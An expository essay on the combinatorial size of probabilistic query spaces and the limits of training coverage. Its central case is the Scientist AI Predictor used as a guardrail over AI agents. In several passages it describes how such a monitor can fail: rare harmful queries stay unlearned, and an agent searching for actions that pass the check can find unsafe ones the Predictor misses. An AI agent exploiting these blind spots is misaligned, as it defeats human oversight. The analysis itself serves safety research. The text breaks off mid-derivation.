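# The combinatorial size of query spaces and the limits of training coverage

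## What it means to train a network to answer any question

Many practical questions have the form "how probable is y, given x?". A doctor might ask how probable a disease is given a test result, and an insurer might ask how probable a flood is given a postcode. Researchers in machine learning hope to train a single neural network that takes in any such question about a large set of variables and returns a number between 0 and 1. The number of possible questions grows exponentially with the number of variables, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. People disagree about whether to trust the network's answers to the rest. This disagreement matters most when people want to use such a network as a safety device. The main case is Scientist AI, a design that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

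A *query* is a question of the form "how probable is y, given x?". The *evidence* is the set of variables with given values (the x part), and the *target* is the variable whose probability we want (the y part).

### A garden with three variables

Take a garden and three yes-or-no variables: whether it rained overnight, whether the sprinkler ran, and whether the grass is wet in the morning. Rain falls on one night in five. The gardener dislikes wasting water, so the sprinkler runs on half of the dry nights but on only a tenth of the rainy ones. A joint table gives the probability of every combination (the numbers are invented):

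| Rain | Sprinkler | Grass | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | wet | 0.019 |
| yes | on | dry | 0.001 |
| yes | off | wet | 0.162 |
| yes | off | dry | 0.018 |
| no | on | wet | 0.360 |
| no | on | dry | 0.040 |
| no | off | wet | 0.020 |
| no | off | dry | 0.380 |

Someone finds the grass wet and wonders whether it rained. Wet grass is the evidence and rain is the target. The probabilities in the four rows with wet grass add up to 0.561, and those in the two of these rows with rain add up to 0.181, so the probability that it rained, given the wet grass, is 0.181 / 0.561, or about 0.32.

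The query did not include the sprinkler, so the calculation added the row where it ran to the row where it didn't. This is *marginalization*, which means summing over every possible value of the variables that a query leaves out.

Bayes' rule reaches the same answer by another route:

P(rain | wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) / P(wet) = 0.905 × 0.2 / 0.561 ≈ 0.32

The 0.2 is the *prior*, the probability of rain before anyone looks at the grass. The 0.32 is the *posterior*, the probability of rain given the prior and the evidence. The rule is useful because people usually know how causes produce effects (rain wets grass nine times in ten) and want to reason from the wet grass back to the rain. The same arithmetic works for hypothetical evidence, such as "Suppose the grass is wet tomorrow."

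Interventions do not. Imagine first that somebody notices the sprinkler was off last night, and asks how probable wet grass is. The rows with the sprinkler off add up to 0.580, the wet ones among them to 0.182, and the answer is about 0.31. Now imagine a neighbour who shuts the valve every evening without looking at the sky. That is an *intervention*: setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. The notation is do(sprinkler = off). Rain keeps its probability of 0.2, and with the sprinkler off the grass is wet after 90% of rainy nights and 5% of dry ones, so

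P(wet | do(sprinkler = off)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

The difference between 0.31 and 0.22 comes entirely from the rain. When the gardener decides whether to run the sprinkler, seeing it idle raises the probability of rain from 0.20 to 0.31, but when the neighbour decides, the probability stays at 0.20.

The second calculation also relied on the fact that rain influences the sprinkler and not the reverse, which the table does not show. The same eight numbers would fit a garden in which the sprinkler influences the rain, and there the answer to the interventional question would be 0.31. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that when two variables are correlated, passive observation usually does not reveal which one causes the other, though an intervention would have quite different effects in the two cases. So a network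 that is supposed to answer interventional queries has to learn from more than a table of frequencies.

### From eight rows to a world

A table of three yes-or-no variables has only eight rows, but each further variable doubles it, and a query that leaves thirty variables unmentioned requires summing more than a billion terms. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with rain and wet grass in their 2025 proposal. The chance of wet grass given rain may be easy to estimate, but estimating the chance of rain given wet grass means considering snow, sleet, sun and all their combinations, plus anything else the question leaves out, such as whether someone turned on a sprinkler. Most questions people ask are hard in this way, because people rarely list all the causes of the thing they ask about.

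In practice, the table is unknown, and many theories could have produced the available data. The Bayesian treatment is to spread belief over the theories too. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it assigns to the observed data. In Scientist AI, the prior favours short theories, so each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior weight. The answer to a query is then the average of the theories' answers, using the weights that combine the prior and the data.

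Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and are equally short, and a proposed action has a 40% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. The posterior probability of harm is 20%. Ordinary training methods don't particularly favor that answer, because a network that assigns all its probability to either theory fits the data just as well, so the trained network might return 40% or zero. Bengio and colleagues regard avoiding such arbitrary confidence as one of the main attractions of the Bayesian approach for safety.

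So the network's target is a well-defined correct answer, provided the prior and the data give the evidence nonzero probability. Computing that answer exactly is infeasible for any model of interesting size.

### Paying for the answers in advance

One way around this is to approximate each answer when somebody asks for it. The simplest method, Monte Carlo estimation, is to simulate many random nights in the garden, keep the ones that end with wet grass, and calculate the fraction of those that had rain. Estimating the 0.32 to within about one percentage point (one standard error) takes about 2,200 nights with wet grass, and so about 3,900 simulated nights in total, which requires little compute. But if the evidence turns up only once in a million simulations, the same precision takes over two billion of them, nearly all of which are discarded. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid most of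 this waste by moving through the possibilities in small random steps, but when the plausible explanations are far apart, they can take exponentially long to get from one to another. With either approach, each new query requires starting over.

*Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman, 2016) defines *amortized inference* as using earlier inferences, or other precomputation, to make later ones faster. In its neural form, a network is trained once on many queries, which takes a lot of computing power, and then answers a new query in a single pass.

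Jain and colleagues describe a simple training procedure. In the garden example, it draws a random query, such as "rain, given wet grass", simulates a night that matches the evidence, and records 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. The network takes the query and outputs a number q, and the procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between q and the recorded value. It then repeats these steps with another query and another simulated night. For an interventional query, only the simulation changes (the valve is shut whatever the weather).

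It may seem odd that the correct answer never enters this procedure. The loss compares the network's number with one random outcome, and a single outcome is a terrible guide to a probability. But over many wet mornings the average loss from returning q is

0.32 × (1 − q)² + 0.68 × q²

and the value of q that makes this smallest is 0.32. The noise averages out, and the best that the network can do is to return the very probability that nobody could afford to compute. Jain and colleagues say that the network will converge on it, given enough capacity and long enough training.

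Speed is the obvious gain, but the larger hope is that the network will learn structure that many queries share. Jain and colleagues cautiously suggest that it therefore "may not need" an exponential number of examples before it gives good answers on new inputs.

Training a network to answer any question means giving up control over the individual answer. Someone who estimates a probability by sampling can double the number of samples, see whether the estimate changes, and work out a rough margin of error from the spread. A single pass through a trained network produces only a number, with no indication of whether training went badly for similar queries.

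### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his co-authors worry that current methods of training AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals, can give them goals that no one intended. They propose an alternative called Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but is meant to have no goals of its own. The 2025 version combines a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, with an "inference machine", an amortized network that answers questions. The theories can supply simulated training examples for the inference machine, so the number of examples depends on computing power rather than on the amount of observed data.

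*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the question-answering component the Predictor. Its variables are true-or-false statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." "Hello!" is not such a statement, but the claim that a certain person said hello is. The Predictor takes two statements, or logical combinations of statements, and estimates the posterior probability of one given the other. Most text enters the training data as a record that somebody made a claim, and the Predictor must estimate separately whether the claim is true. Training must also include interventional queries, particularly about what would happen if the system released a given answer.

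The 2025 proposal describes three intended uses for the Predictor: speeding up scientific research, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping people build more capable systems safely. In research, the Predictor answers questions. It can also check another system's actions as part of a *guardrail*. When an AI agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the probability that the action leads to some specified harm, and surrounding software blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

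An answer from the Predictor can be wrong in two ways. The posterior itself may be off because the data are thin or the prior is bad, and Bengio and colleagues say this can happen. Or the posterior may be fine and the network may fail to match it, returning 0.02 where the posterior is 0.32. The number of possible queries matters for this second kind of error, which would remain a problem even if the data were perfect.

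A scientist can tolerate an occasional wrong answer to an unusual question, because she can look for other evidence or run an experiment before relying on a surprising number. A guardrail acts on the number immediately. If an agent proposes a million actions and the Predictor badly underestimates the harm of one in every 100,000, ten harmful actions go through even though the Predictor's average accuracy is very high.

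Training is not good at removing misses of this sort. If a query makes up one thousandth of the training questions, an error as large as 0.5 on it adds only 0.00025 to the average squared error, which small inaccuracies elsewhere can easily hide. People also most want a guardrail for unusual questions, since a proposal to do something dangerous and new tends to involve circumstances that seldom occur together in the data. And if the agent searches for actions that pass the check, the error rate on typical actions may be a poor guide, because the search will find unsafe actions that the Predictor misses along with safe ones.

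Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries. They therefore require the training objective to give safety-related queries a non-negligible weight. How much protection this provides depends partly on how many safety-related queries there are.

### The coverage argument

The argument against relying on such a network is that the number of possible queries grows exponentially with the number of variables, so any feasible amount of training covers only a vanishing fraction of them. The training loss does not measure the network's answers to the rest, so a low loss does not by itself show that those answers are right.

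People who think the problem is manageable have three replies. *Compositional generalization* is the idea that a network can learn the parts of questions in some combinations and then answer correctly when those parts appear in new ones. A *structured world model* consists of local mechanisms, such as how rain wets grass and how the gardener treats the valve, from which a program can compute the answer to any query. A *query-time check* is a test or extra computation that the system runs on an answer when its query arrives.

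## How fast the number of possible questions grows

The garden is small enough to count its questions by hand. In any query, each variable is evidence, target or unobserved, and the role of one variable does not restrict the roles of the others. Three variables therefore allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments of roles, and n variables allow 3^n. Such an assignment is a *query pattern*. "Grass is evidence, rain is the target, the sprinkler is unobserved" is a pattern, whatever the state of the grass. Belghazi, Oquab and colleagues (2019), in *Learning about an exponential amount of conditional distributions*, give the same figure, writing it as O(3^d) for d variables. (Strictly, 2^n of the patterns have no target and so ask nothing, which leaves 19 in the garden.)

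A pattern leaves out the observed values, which can change the answer. For example, the probability of rain is 0.32 given wet grass and 0.04 given dry grass, so these are two questions with the same pattern. In a question with a single target, the target can be any of the n variables, and each of the others is unmentioned, observed to be "yes" or observed to be "no". That makes n·3^(n−1) questions, or 3 × 9 = 27 in the garden. (This equals the number of patterns only because n is 3.) "No rain" doesn't count as a separate target because its probability is one minus the probability of rain.

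Interventions give each of the other variables two more options, because someone may set it to "yes" or "no". Each then has five options instead of three, so the count is n·5^(n−1), or 75 in the garden example.

People also ask about compound events, such as whether exactly one of the rain and the sprinkler watered the grass. Each event corresponds to the set of rows in the joint table where it is true. The garden's eight rows therefore give 2^8 = 256 events, and n variables give 2^(2^n). A conditional question about two such events, "how probable is A, given B?", divides the rows into those where B is false, those where both are true, and those where only B is true. That makes 3^(2^n) questions, or 6,561 in the garden, including one whose condition is impossible. Both counts grow doubly exponentially, and each added variable squares them.

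Logicians can also join whole conditionals with "and" and "or". *Boolean algebras of conditionals, probability and logic* (2020) contains a proof that n basic possibilities then become n! basic possibilities, which give 2^(n!) statements. For the garden's eight rows, 8! is 40,320, so the number of statements is 2^40,320, which has more than 12,000 digits.

### What a large training run could touch

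Suppose a training run uses 10^15 queries, which would take about 32 years at a million per second. The last column gives the largest share of the possible queries that the run could cover with 100 variables, assuming it never repeats one.

| Kind | Formula | n = 5 | n = 20 | n = 100 | Share at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query patterns | 3^n | 243 | 3.5 × 10^9 | 5.2 × 10^47 | 1.9 × 10^−33 |
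| One target, observed values | n·3^(n−1) | 405 | 2.3 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^49 | 5.8 × 10^−35 |
| One target, observed or set values | n·5^(n−1) | 3,125 | 3.8 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^71 | 6.3 × 10^−57 |
| Compound events | 2^(2^n) | 4.3 × 10^9 | 315,653 digits | about 4 × 10^29 digits | effectively zero |

With up to 20 variables, the training run could include every single-target query, even counting interventions. If it drew queries uniformly at random, though, it would miss about 7% of the 3.8 × 10^14 possible at 20 variables. Even with full coverage, a single noisy outcome per query would not be enough to average out the noise.

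More computing power raises the limit only slightly. With observed values only, 10^15 queries are enough for 29 variables, and 10^18 are enough for 35. With interventions, the same thousandfold increase raises the limit from 20 variables to 24.

### Questions in ordinary language

Bengio and colleagues (2026) define the *query family* of the Predictor in Scientist AI as a set of pairs of statements (x, y). The statements can be basic or compound and are not drawn from a fixed list of 100 variables, but their length in tokens (words or fragments of words) is limited. Bengio and colleagues expect y to be short in practice and x to be in *conjunctive normal form*, which is a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins statements or their negations with "or", as in "(it rained or the sprinkler ran) and (the grass is not dry)". Any logical combination can take this form, although the result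 is sometimes exponentially longer than the original.

The limit on length makes the family finite, and it also makes the doubly exponential count matter much less. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^141 strings of 30 tokens, which is tiny compared with the number of events over 20 variables. Specifying a typical event takes about a million bits, or some 67,000 tokens. Nearly all compound events have no short description, so nobody will ever ask about them.

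Even for short questions, the count grows exponentially with the permitted length. With 1,000 basic statements, there are about 2.7 × 10^29 possible contexts of five clauses, where each clause joins two statements or their negations. Each context mentions at most ten statements and fits into a paragraph. Even if only one in a trillion of these contexts made sense, 10^15 training queries could cover less than 1% of the sensible ones.

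The language also grows by building new statements from existing ones. Because releasing an answer can change the world, Bengio and colleagues add statements about the binary digits of the system's released answers for every pair of statements already in the language. If the garden's three variables were the basic statements and answers had 16 binary digits, the first round would add 256 × 256 × 16, or about a million, new statements, which can also appear in queries. The language does not yet cover interventions on released answers, which Bengio and colleagues leave to later work, so a count of the language excludes them.

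### Questions nobody asks

An obvious objection is that most of these questions are absurd, so it shouldn't matter that training never covered them. Nobody wants to know, for example, how probable rain is in Montreal given the price of tin in 1911 and the handedness of six violinists.

One real example is the *masked diffusion model*, a language model that learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text from the visible ones. Each choice of which tokens to hide is a query pattern. Most language models instead predict each token from the ones before it. According to Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, such a left-to-right model learns L kinds of prediction for a text of L tokens, while a masked model faces a number exponential in L. *Test-Time Scaling in Diffusion LLMs via Hidden Semi-Autoregressive Experts* (2025) describes many of the extra predictions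 as ill-posed, for example when nearly the whole text is hidden and the model must guess from a few scattered words.

Some questions have a definite answer that no efficient method can find. For example, if a text contains a passage and its cryptographic hash, computing the hash from the passage is easy, but recovering the passage from the hash is infeasible. Kim, Shah and their co-authors show, relying partly on a conjecture from statistical physics, that much simpler data also produce intractable questions, even for an algorithm that knows the whole distribution. A model that can choose which blank to fill next can avoid many of these questions. On Sudoku puzzles, the same trained model had under 7% accuracy when it filled the cells in random order and almost 90% when it started with the cells it predicted with the most confidence.

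If only a few of the patterns will arise in use, training can concentrate on those. In *Stop Training for the Worst*, Kim, Geuter and colleagues (2026) start from a fully hidden text, reveal the true tokens at the positions where the current model is most confident, and repeat. Each partly revealed text becomes a training example. The training patterns then match those that arise when the finished model writes text, a negligible fraction of all possible patterns. A model with 125 million parameters reached the same accuracy about 2.3 times faster this way than with random hiding.

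The objection is sound when the questions are known in advance. In masked diffusion, the model's own selection rule determines the questions, and the designers can run the same rule during training. A guardrail has no control over its questions, because they depend on what another system proposes to do.

Even after absurd questions are ruled out, the sensible ones can still be unfamiliar. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that in Wikitext-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, 6% of two-word sequences and 31% of three-word sequences in the held-back text did not appear in the training portion. This was ordinary prose by people who were not trying to be original, and whole questions are much longer than three words. However, these figures measure only wording, and a question that is worded in a new way may have been asked before in other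 words.

### Questions that share an answer

Many questions must have the same answer because some of the evidence is irrelevant. Suppose that a village records whether its river is high on each of 100 days, and that each day's level depends directly only on the level the day before. If Tuesday's and Thursday's levels are known, the other 97 add no information about Wednesday's. For any target day, only the nearest known reading on each side matters, and either may be missing. Across all target days, there are 666,700 possible combinations of the positions and values of these readings. The 1.7 × 10^49 single-target queries about the river therefore have at most 666,700 distinct answers.

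An algorithm can find such redundancies quickly if the links between the variables in a network are known. *Bayes-Ball* (2013) presents one that follows the links outward from the target and separates the observations that a query needs from those that cannot affect its answer. The saving depends on how sparse the links are, and it is much smaller in the garden example. Given wet grass, learning that the sprinkler was off raises the probability of rain from 0.32 to 0.89, and learning that it was on lowers it to 0.05.

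The *chain rule* of probability provides another kind of redundancy. It breaks a question about several targets into questions about one target each:

P(rain and wet) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain) = 0.2 × 0.905 = 0.181

Lázaro-Gredilla, Lehrach and colleagues (2020) point out in *Query Training* that a system that can find the probability of any single variable from any partial evidence can also answer every other probabilistic query, in a number of steps that grows only linearly with the number of targets. This removes the need to train on patterns with several targets. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) counts the remaining single-target patterns by the size k of the evidence set. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the evidence and n − k possible targets for each, so the total over all k is n·2^(n−1). The garden has 3 + 6 + 3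 = 12 such patterns.

Not all of these patterns are necessary. In *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2022) number the variables and always predict the highest-numbered variable in a set from the others, so each non-empty set needs only one single-target pattern. This reduces the number of patterns in the garden example from 12 to 7. Any conditional probability is then a ratio of two products, as in the earlier calculation of rain given wet grass.

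Some of the remaining patterns come up in far more calculations than others, and Shih and his co-authors give those more weight in training. Their networks fitted text, images and tables of numbers better than earlier networks that learned every pattern. They argue that a network has limited capacity, and that spreading it over too many questions makes each answer worse.

With 100 variables, though, this only reduces the number of patterns fifty-fold, from 6.3 × 10^31 to 1.3 × 10^30, and the number still grows exponentially. The joint table also grows exponentially. The garden's table has eight rows that must add up to 1, so seven numbers are enough to answer all of its observational questions, including the 6,560 possible ones about compound events. A table for 100 variables needs 2^100 − 1 numbers. The rules of probability alone reduce double exponential growth to single exponential growth.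 Reducing it further requires a structure like the river's, where most variables have no direct effect on each other.

Deriving some answers from others is also a problem because a network's answers need not obey the rules of probability. A network could return 0.2 for rain, 0.905 for wet grass given rain, 0.561 for wet grass, and 0.02 for rain given wet grass. The first three numbers imply 0.32 for the fourth, but nothing in a single pass through the network enforces this. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues acknowledge that in their own system, two ways of computing the same joint probability can give different results, although training pushes the results closer together. *Arbitrary Conditional Distributions with Energy*, a 2021 paper on a similar kind of network, leaves a true solution to future work. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports that earlier studies found the same problem in language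 models, whose probability judgments violate simple rules such as the requirement that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

Checking for all such conflicts is hard. Two sets of conditional probabilities, one for x given y and one for y given x, may not fit any joint distribution. Checking whether they do is easy when both are written out as tables. Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, proves that the check becomes intractable when compact arithmetic circuits encode the probabilities, a setting meant to include neural networks. Redundancy reduces the number of separate facts a network has to learn, but answers that ought to agree may still conflict.

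### Questions with few conditions

The most effective reply to the count is that real questions tend to be short. A doctor may ask about a disease given two symptoms and a test result, and leave out the patient's other 96 measurements. With at most three pieces of evidence from 100 yes-or-no variables, the number of evidence sets, counting their values, is

1 + 200 + 19,800 + 1,293,600 ≈ 1.3 million

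Pairing them with targets gives about 127 million queries. The run of 10^15 training queries could include each one almost eight million times, which is plenty to average out the noise. So the coverage argument fails for fixed-size questions about a modest list of variables.

Training can cover the possible queries only if the list of statements and the number of conditions both stay small. If the number of conditions stays at three but the list grows to 100,000 statements, there are about 1.3 × 10^15 evidence sets and 1.3 × 10^20 queries, and the same training run could cover at most one query in 130,000. The growth is still polynomial (doubling the list multiplies the evidence sets by about eight), but even 100,000 statements would describe little of the world. If the list instead stays at 100 statements and the number of conditions rises to 20, there are 5.6 × 10^26 evidence sets.

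A guardrail is likely to face both kinds of growth. To judge whether an AI agent's proposed action is harmful, it may need information about the action, the systems it affects, the agent's permissions and the agent's previous dozen steps. If most of this is left out, training can cover the resulting question well, but the answer may not suit the actual case. In the garden example, 0.32 is the correct probability of rain given only that the grass is wet, but it is a bad estimate for somebody who also knows that the sprinkler was off. Whether a network can work out the answers to long questions from the answers to short ones depends on how the pieces of evidence combine.

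### What the count can settle

The river allows about 1.7 × 10^49 single-target queries with observed values, and so does a world of 100 yes-or-no variables whose joint table follows no rule. For the river, 199 numbers determine every answer (one for the first day and two for each day after it). For the other world, it takes about 1.3 × 10^30 numbers, more than any computer could store. A network might learn the river from a modest sample of questions, but no feasible amount of training would be enough for it to learn the other world's table.

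The number of possible questions is a poor measure of how hard they are to answer. Children learn to multiply 20-digit numbers from a few pages of exercises, even though there are about 8 × 10^39 pairs of them. But the number does limit how many answers training can check. For long questions about more than a few dozen variables, almost every answer will be an extrapolation, so we can trust it only if the questions share some regularity and we have evidence that the network has learned it.

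## What a sample of questions fixes and what it leaves open

A training query distribution has *full support* if every possible query has a probability above zero. This is easy to achieve, even if the training run samples only a few of those queries. For queries of up to 30 tokens, a program can pick a length between 1 and 30 at random and then pick each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. This distribution has full support, but any particular 30-token query has a probability of about 4 × 10^−143, so a run of 10^15 queries has only about a 4 × 10^−128 chance of including it.

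Full support is a property of the sampling procedure, while coverage is a property of a particular run and depends on which queries that run drew. The error on the undrawn queries is a property of the trained network, and neither full support nor coverage determines it. A network that has learned how the village river behaves can answer every question about it correctly after training on almost none of them, while another network could train on 99% of the questions and get all the rest wrong.

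### What full support buys

Jain and colleagues make full support a condition for the convergence of generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build an object such as a molecule piece by piece. Full support means that the sampling procedure has some chance of visiting every partly built object. Training penalizes violations of a rule at each of these objects (roughly, as much probability must flow in as flows out). Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, shows that with full support, a loss of zero means the rule holds everywhere. If the sampling procedure never visits some partly built object, the violation there can be arbitrarily large while the loss is still zero. The simplest remedy is to choose the next piece uniformly at random some of the time, instead of always following the current network.

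The same reasoning applies to the squared loss from the garden example. For a query with posterior p and answer q, its average over many outcomes is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No answer can remove the p(1 − p), which comes from the randomness of the outcomes. The rest is the squared distance from the posterior. If π is the probability of drawing the query in training, the part of the expected loss that the network can influence is

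J = the sum, over all queries, of π × (q − p)²

If every π is above zero, J is zero only when every answer equals the posterior. If some query has a π of zero, its answer can be anything without affecting J.

Bengio and colleagues make this a formal requirement for Scientist AI in their 2026 paper: the training objective must be zero for the posterior and positive for every other Predictor. They don't commit to a formula, but they do require a weighted average of losses on individual queries, as in J. When each loss compares one answer with its own target, the requirement can hold only with full support. (A loss that also penalizes conflicts between answers might manage without it, since three of the garden's probabilities already imply a fourth.)

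At the optimum, J is zero and the Predictor gives no wrong answers, even on queries that the run never drew. A Predictor that is accurate on common queries but underestimates harm on rare ones cannot be optimal, however rare those queries are.

### Short of the optimum

No realistic run gets J to exactly zero. Deleu attributes the remaining error in GFlowNets to the limited range of functions a network can represent and to finite optimization. Both limits apply here too, and uniqueness guarantees much less when J is above zero.

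For example, if training draws uniformly from the 2.3 × 10^10 single-target queries about 20 variables, the network can have a J of 10^-6 and still be off by 0.5 on about 93,000 of them.

Under the requirement in the 2026 paper, the answer to each query must also approach the posterior as J falls to zero. But how small J has to be depends on the query's weight. To guarantee from J alone that an answer is within 0.1 of the posterior, J must be below 0.01 × π. That is about 4 × 10^−13 with 20 variables. For the 30-token query, it is about 4 × 10^−145, which no estimate from sampled queries could distinguish from zero.

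Training also never uses J itself, which is an average over all queries. The run has only the queries it drew, with one noisy outcome for each draw. Suppose it drew "rain, given wet grass" once, and it rained that night. The answer with the lowest recorded loss on that query is 1, not the posterior of 0.32. So although the posterior is the only minimizer of the expected loss, it usually does not minimize the loss on a finite sample. A network flexible enough to memorize every outcome would fit the sample better but estimate the posterior less accurately. The noise averages out only if the network treats many similar queries alike.

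Any answer to a query that the training run did not draw fits the sample equally well. Two networks that agree on every drawn query therefore fit the data equally well, even if they disagree on every other query. The design of the network and the way training adjusts it determine which one results.

Bengio and colleagues argue that their approach turns generalizing from training to deployment into an optimization problem. More computing power would then bring the network closer to the posterior without more data. But any finite run samples almost none of the possible long queries, and the network still has to generalize from the sampled queries to the rest. The 2026 paper describes its accuracy claims as asymptotic and leaves the size of the error after finite computation to future work.

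### Right on the sample and wrong elsewhere

It is logically possible for a network to be right on every query in the sample and systematically wrong elsewhere. For example, a network could match the posterior except that it answers 0.01 on every undrawn query about harm. Its J would be above zero, but if the undrawn queries had a total probability of one in a million, J would be below one in a million.

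Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a dangerous Predictor, though they do not claim that one is impossible. They group Predictors by their value of J. Within each group, they consider what fraction of randomly initialized networks would be dangerous and by what factor training could increase that fraction. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest fraction multiplied by the largest factor. They expect the fraction to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many wrong answers that fit together, and the factor to be modest because training does not reward a Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

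Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved messages per user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The researchers stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

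The example's independence assumption is weak, though, because a network's errors tend to share causes. A Predictor that never learned that withdrawing from friends is a warning sign could approve all 10,000 messages because of that one gap. The relevant fraction would then be the share of Predictors with the gap, which might be 1% rather than 10^−20,000. The 2026 paper acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that dangerous Predictors may be much less rare if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss barely changes. Rarely drawn queries provide many such directions, since changing the answers to them barely affects J.

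The minimum training weight that the paper requires for safety-related queries applies to the whole group, not to each query. If 10% of the weight is spread evenly over 10^20 safety-related queries, each one has a weight of 10^−21, and a run of 10^15 draws would probably never include any particular one. The theorem also does not cover every way in which undrawn queries could cause harm, because it leaves out honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to limited data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that a search for dangerous Predictors could refute the claim that they are rare but could not, on its own, establish it.

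### How much the run missed

The *missing mass* of a run is the total probability of all the queries it never drew. Suppose a run makes a billion uniform draws from the 2.3 × 10^10 queries about 20 variables. Each query has a chance of 1 − 1/(2.3 × 10^10) of escaping any one draw, so its chance of escaping all of them is

(1 − 1/(2.3 × 10^10))^(10^9) ≈ e^(−0.043) ≈ 0.96

The run therefore leaves about 96% of the probability unseen on average. With this many draws, that amount varies very little from run to run. A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that the chance of the unseen probability exceeding its average by more than 0.001 is less than e^(−1,000).

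This calculation was easy because the distribution was uniform. When the probabilities are unknown, the missing mass can be estimated by dividing the number of queries drawn exactly once by the total number of draws. This is the *Good-Turing estimator*, which *Non-Bayesian Parametric Missing-Mass Estimation* (2021) traces to the effort to break the German Enigma code in the Second World War. In the example, about 958 million of the billion draws would be queries that came up only once, so the estimate is 0.958.

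The estimator works because each draw can be tested against the rest of the sample. If a draw's query doesn't appear among the other draws, a run consisting of only the others would have missed it. Across all draws, the fraction missed in this way is the fraction whose query came up exactly once. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) describes the estimator as a leave-one-out estimate.

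The estimator is accurate in absolute terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for n draws, so with a billion draws the typical error is at most about 0.000025. But *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the missing mass is reliable in relative terms. Suppose that 1,000 common queries have nearly all the probability and one rare query has 10^−10. A billion draws will miss the rare query about 90% of the time. When they do, the estimate will be zero, because every common query will have come up many times. That is off by only 10^−10, but a guardrail that then answered a trillion queries from the same distribution would face the rare one about 100 times.

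It matters whether coverage means a share of the queries or a share of the probability. Suppose that half of the billion draws come from 1,000 common queries and the other half uniformly from the rest. The run still misses about 98% of the queries by count, but their total probability, the missing mass, is only about 49%.

If the network answers every drawn query correctly, its chance of getting a fresh query wrong is at most the missing mass. This guarantee holds even if the network does not generalize. With 20 variables, about 160 billion uniform draws would bring the missing mass down to 0.1%, which is feasible. With 100 variables it would take about 10^50 draws, so the guarantee is useless for long questions. A missing mass near 1 means only that the network's accuracy depends on what can be inferred from the drawn answers about the others, and is not evidence that the network is wrong.

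### When the answers reveal nothing

According to the *no-free-lunch* argument, we can't infer anything about the unsampled answers from the sampled ones unless we assume something about the world. If we simplify each of the garden's 27 single-target questions to "is the probability above one half?", there are 2^27, or about 134 million, ways to assign a yes or a no to all of them. Suppose all of these assignments are equally likely and we learn 20 of the answers. The other seven questions still have 2^7 = 128 possible sets of answers, all equally likely, and for each question half of the sets have a yes. Any method of guessing, whether it looks for patterns or flips coins, therefore gets 3.5 out of seven right on average.

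The mathematics is correct, so any objection must be to the premise that all assignments are equally likely. That premise conflicts with the rules of probability, since many assignments do not correspond to any joint table. But with 100 variables, a joint table that follows no rule would still contain far too many independent numbers for 10^15 queries to determine.

Scientist AI's prior conflicts with the premise much more sharply. A patternless list of answers to the 2.3 × 10^10 queries about 20 variables takes 2.3 × 10^10 bits to write down. Describing the river takes only 199 numbers, or 3,184 bits if each number has 16 binary digits, plus a short description of how to use them. Since every extra bit halves a theory's prior weight, the patternless list starts with a negligible share of the prior. The assumption that the world has structure is therefore built into the posterior that the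 network is supposed to match.

But a short theory can still have answers with no pattern that any feasible network can learn, as with the cryptographic hash. So rejecting the no-free-lunch premise removes a general proof that no network could do better than chance, but it does not show that a network will get the unseen answers right.

### How a few million questions can be enough

Learning theory gives a more constructive reply. Suppose the correct answers come from one rule in a finite set H of candidates. A learner sees random queries with their correct yes-or-no answers and picks any rule in H that fits them all. How many queries does the learner need before that rule is probably a good one?

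Consider a bad rule, which gives the wrong answer with a probability of more than ε on a random query. Its chance of fitting one random query is less than 1 − ε, so its chance of fitting m independent ones is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in H. The chance that any of them fits all m queries is therefore less than |H| × e^(−εm). To make this no larger than a small number δ, it is enough to have

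m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The size of the query space does not appear in this formula. What matters is the number of rules, and only through its logarithm.

For the river, the question might be "is the river more likely than not to be high on this day, given these readings?" With 3,184 bits there are 2^3,184 candidate rivers, and ln|H| is about 2,207. Suppose that we want at most one wrong answer in a thousand, and accept a one-in-a-million chance that the sample misleads us. Then

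m ≥ (2,207 + 14) / 0.001 ≈ 2.2 million

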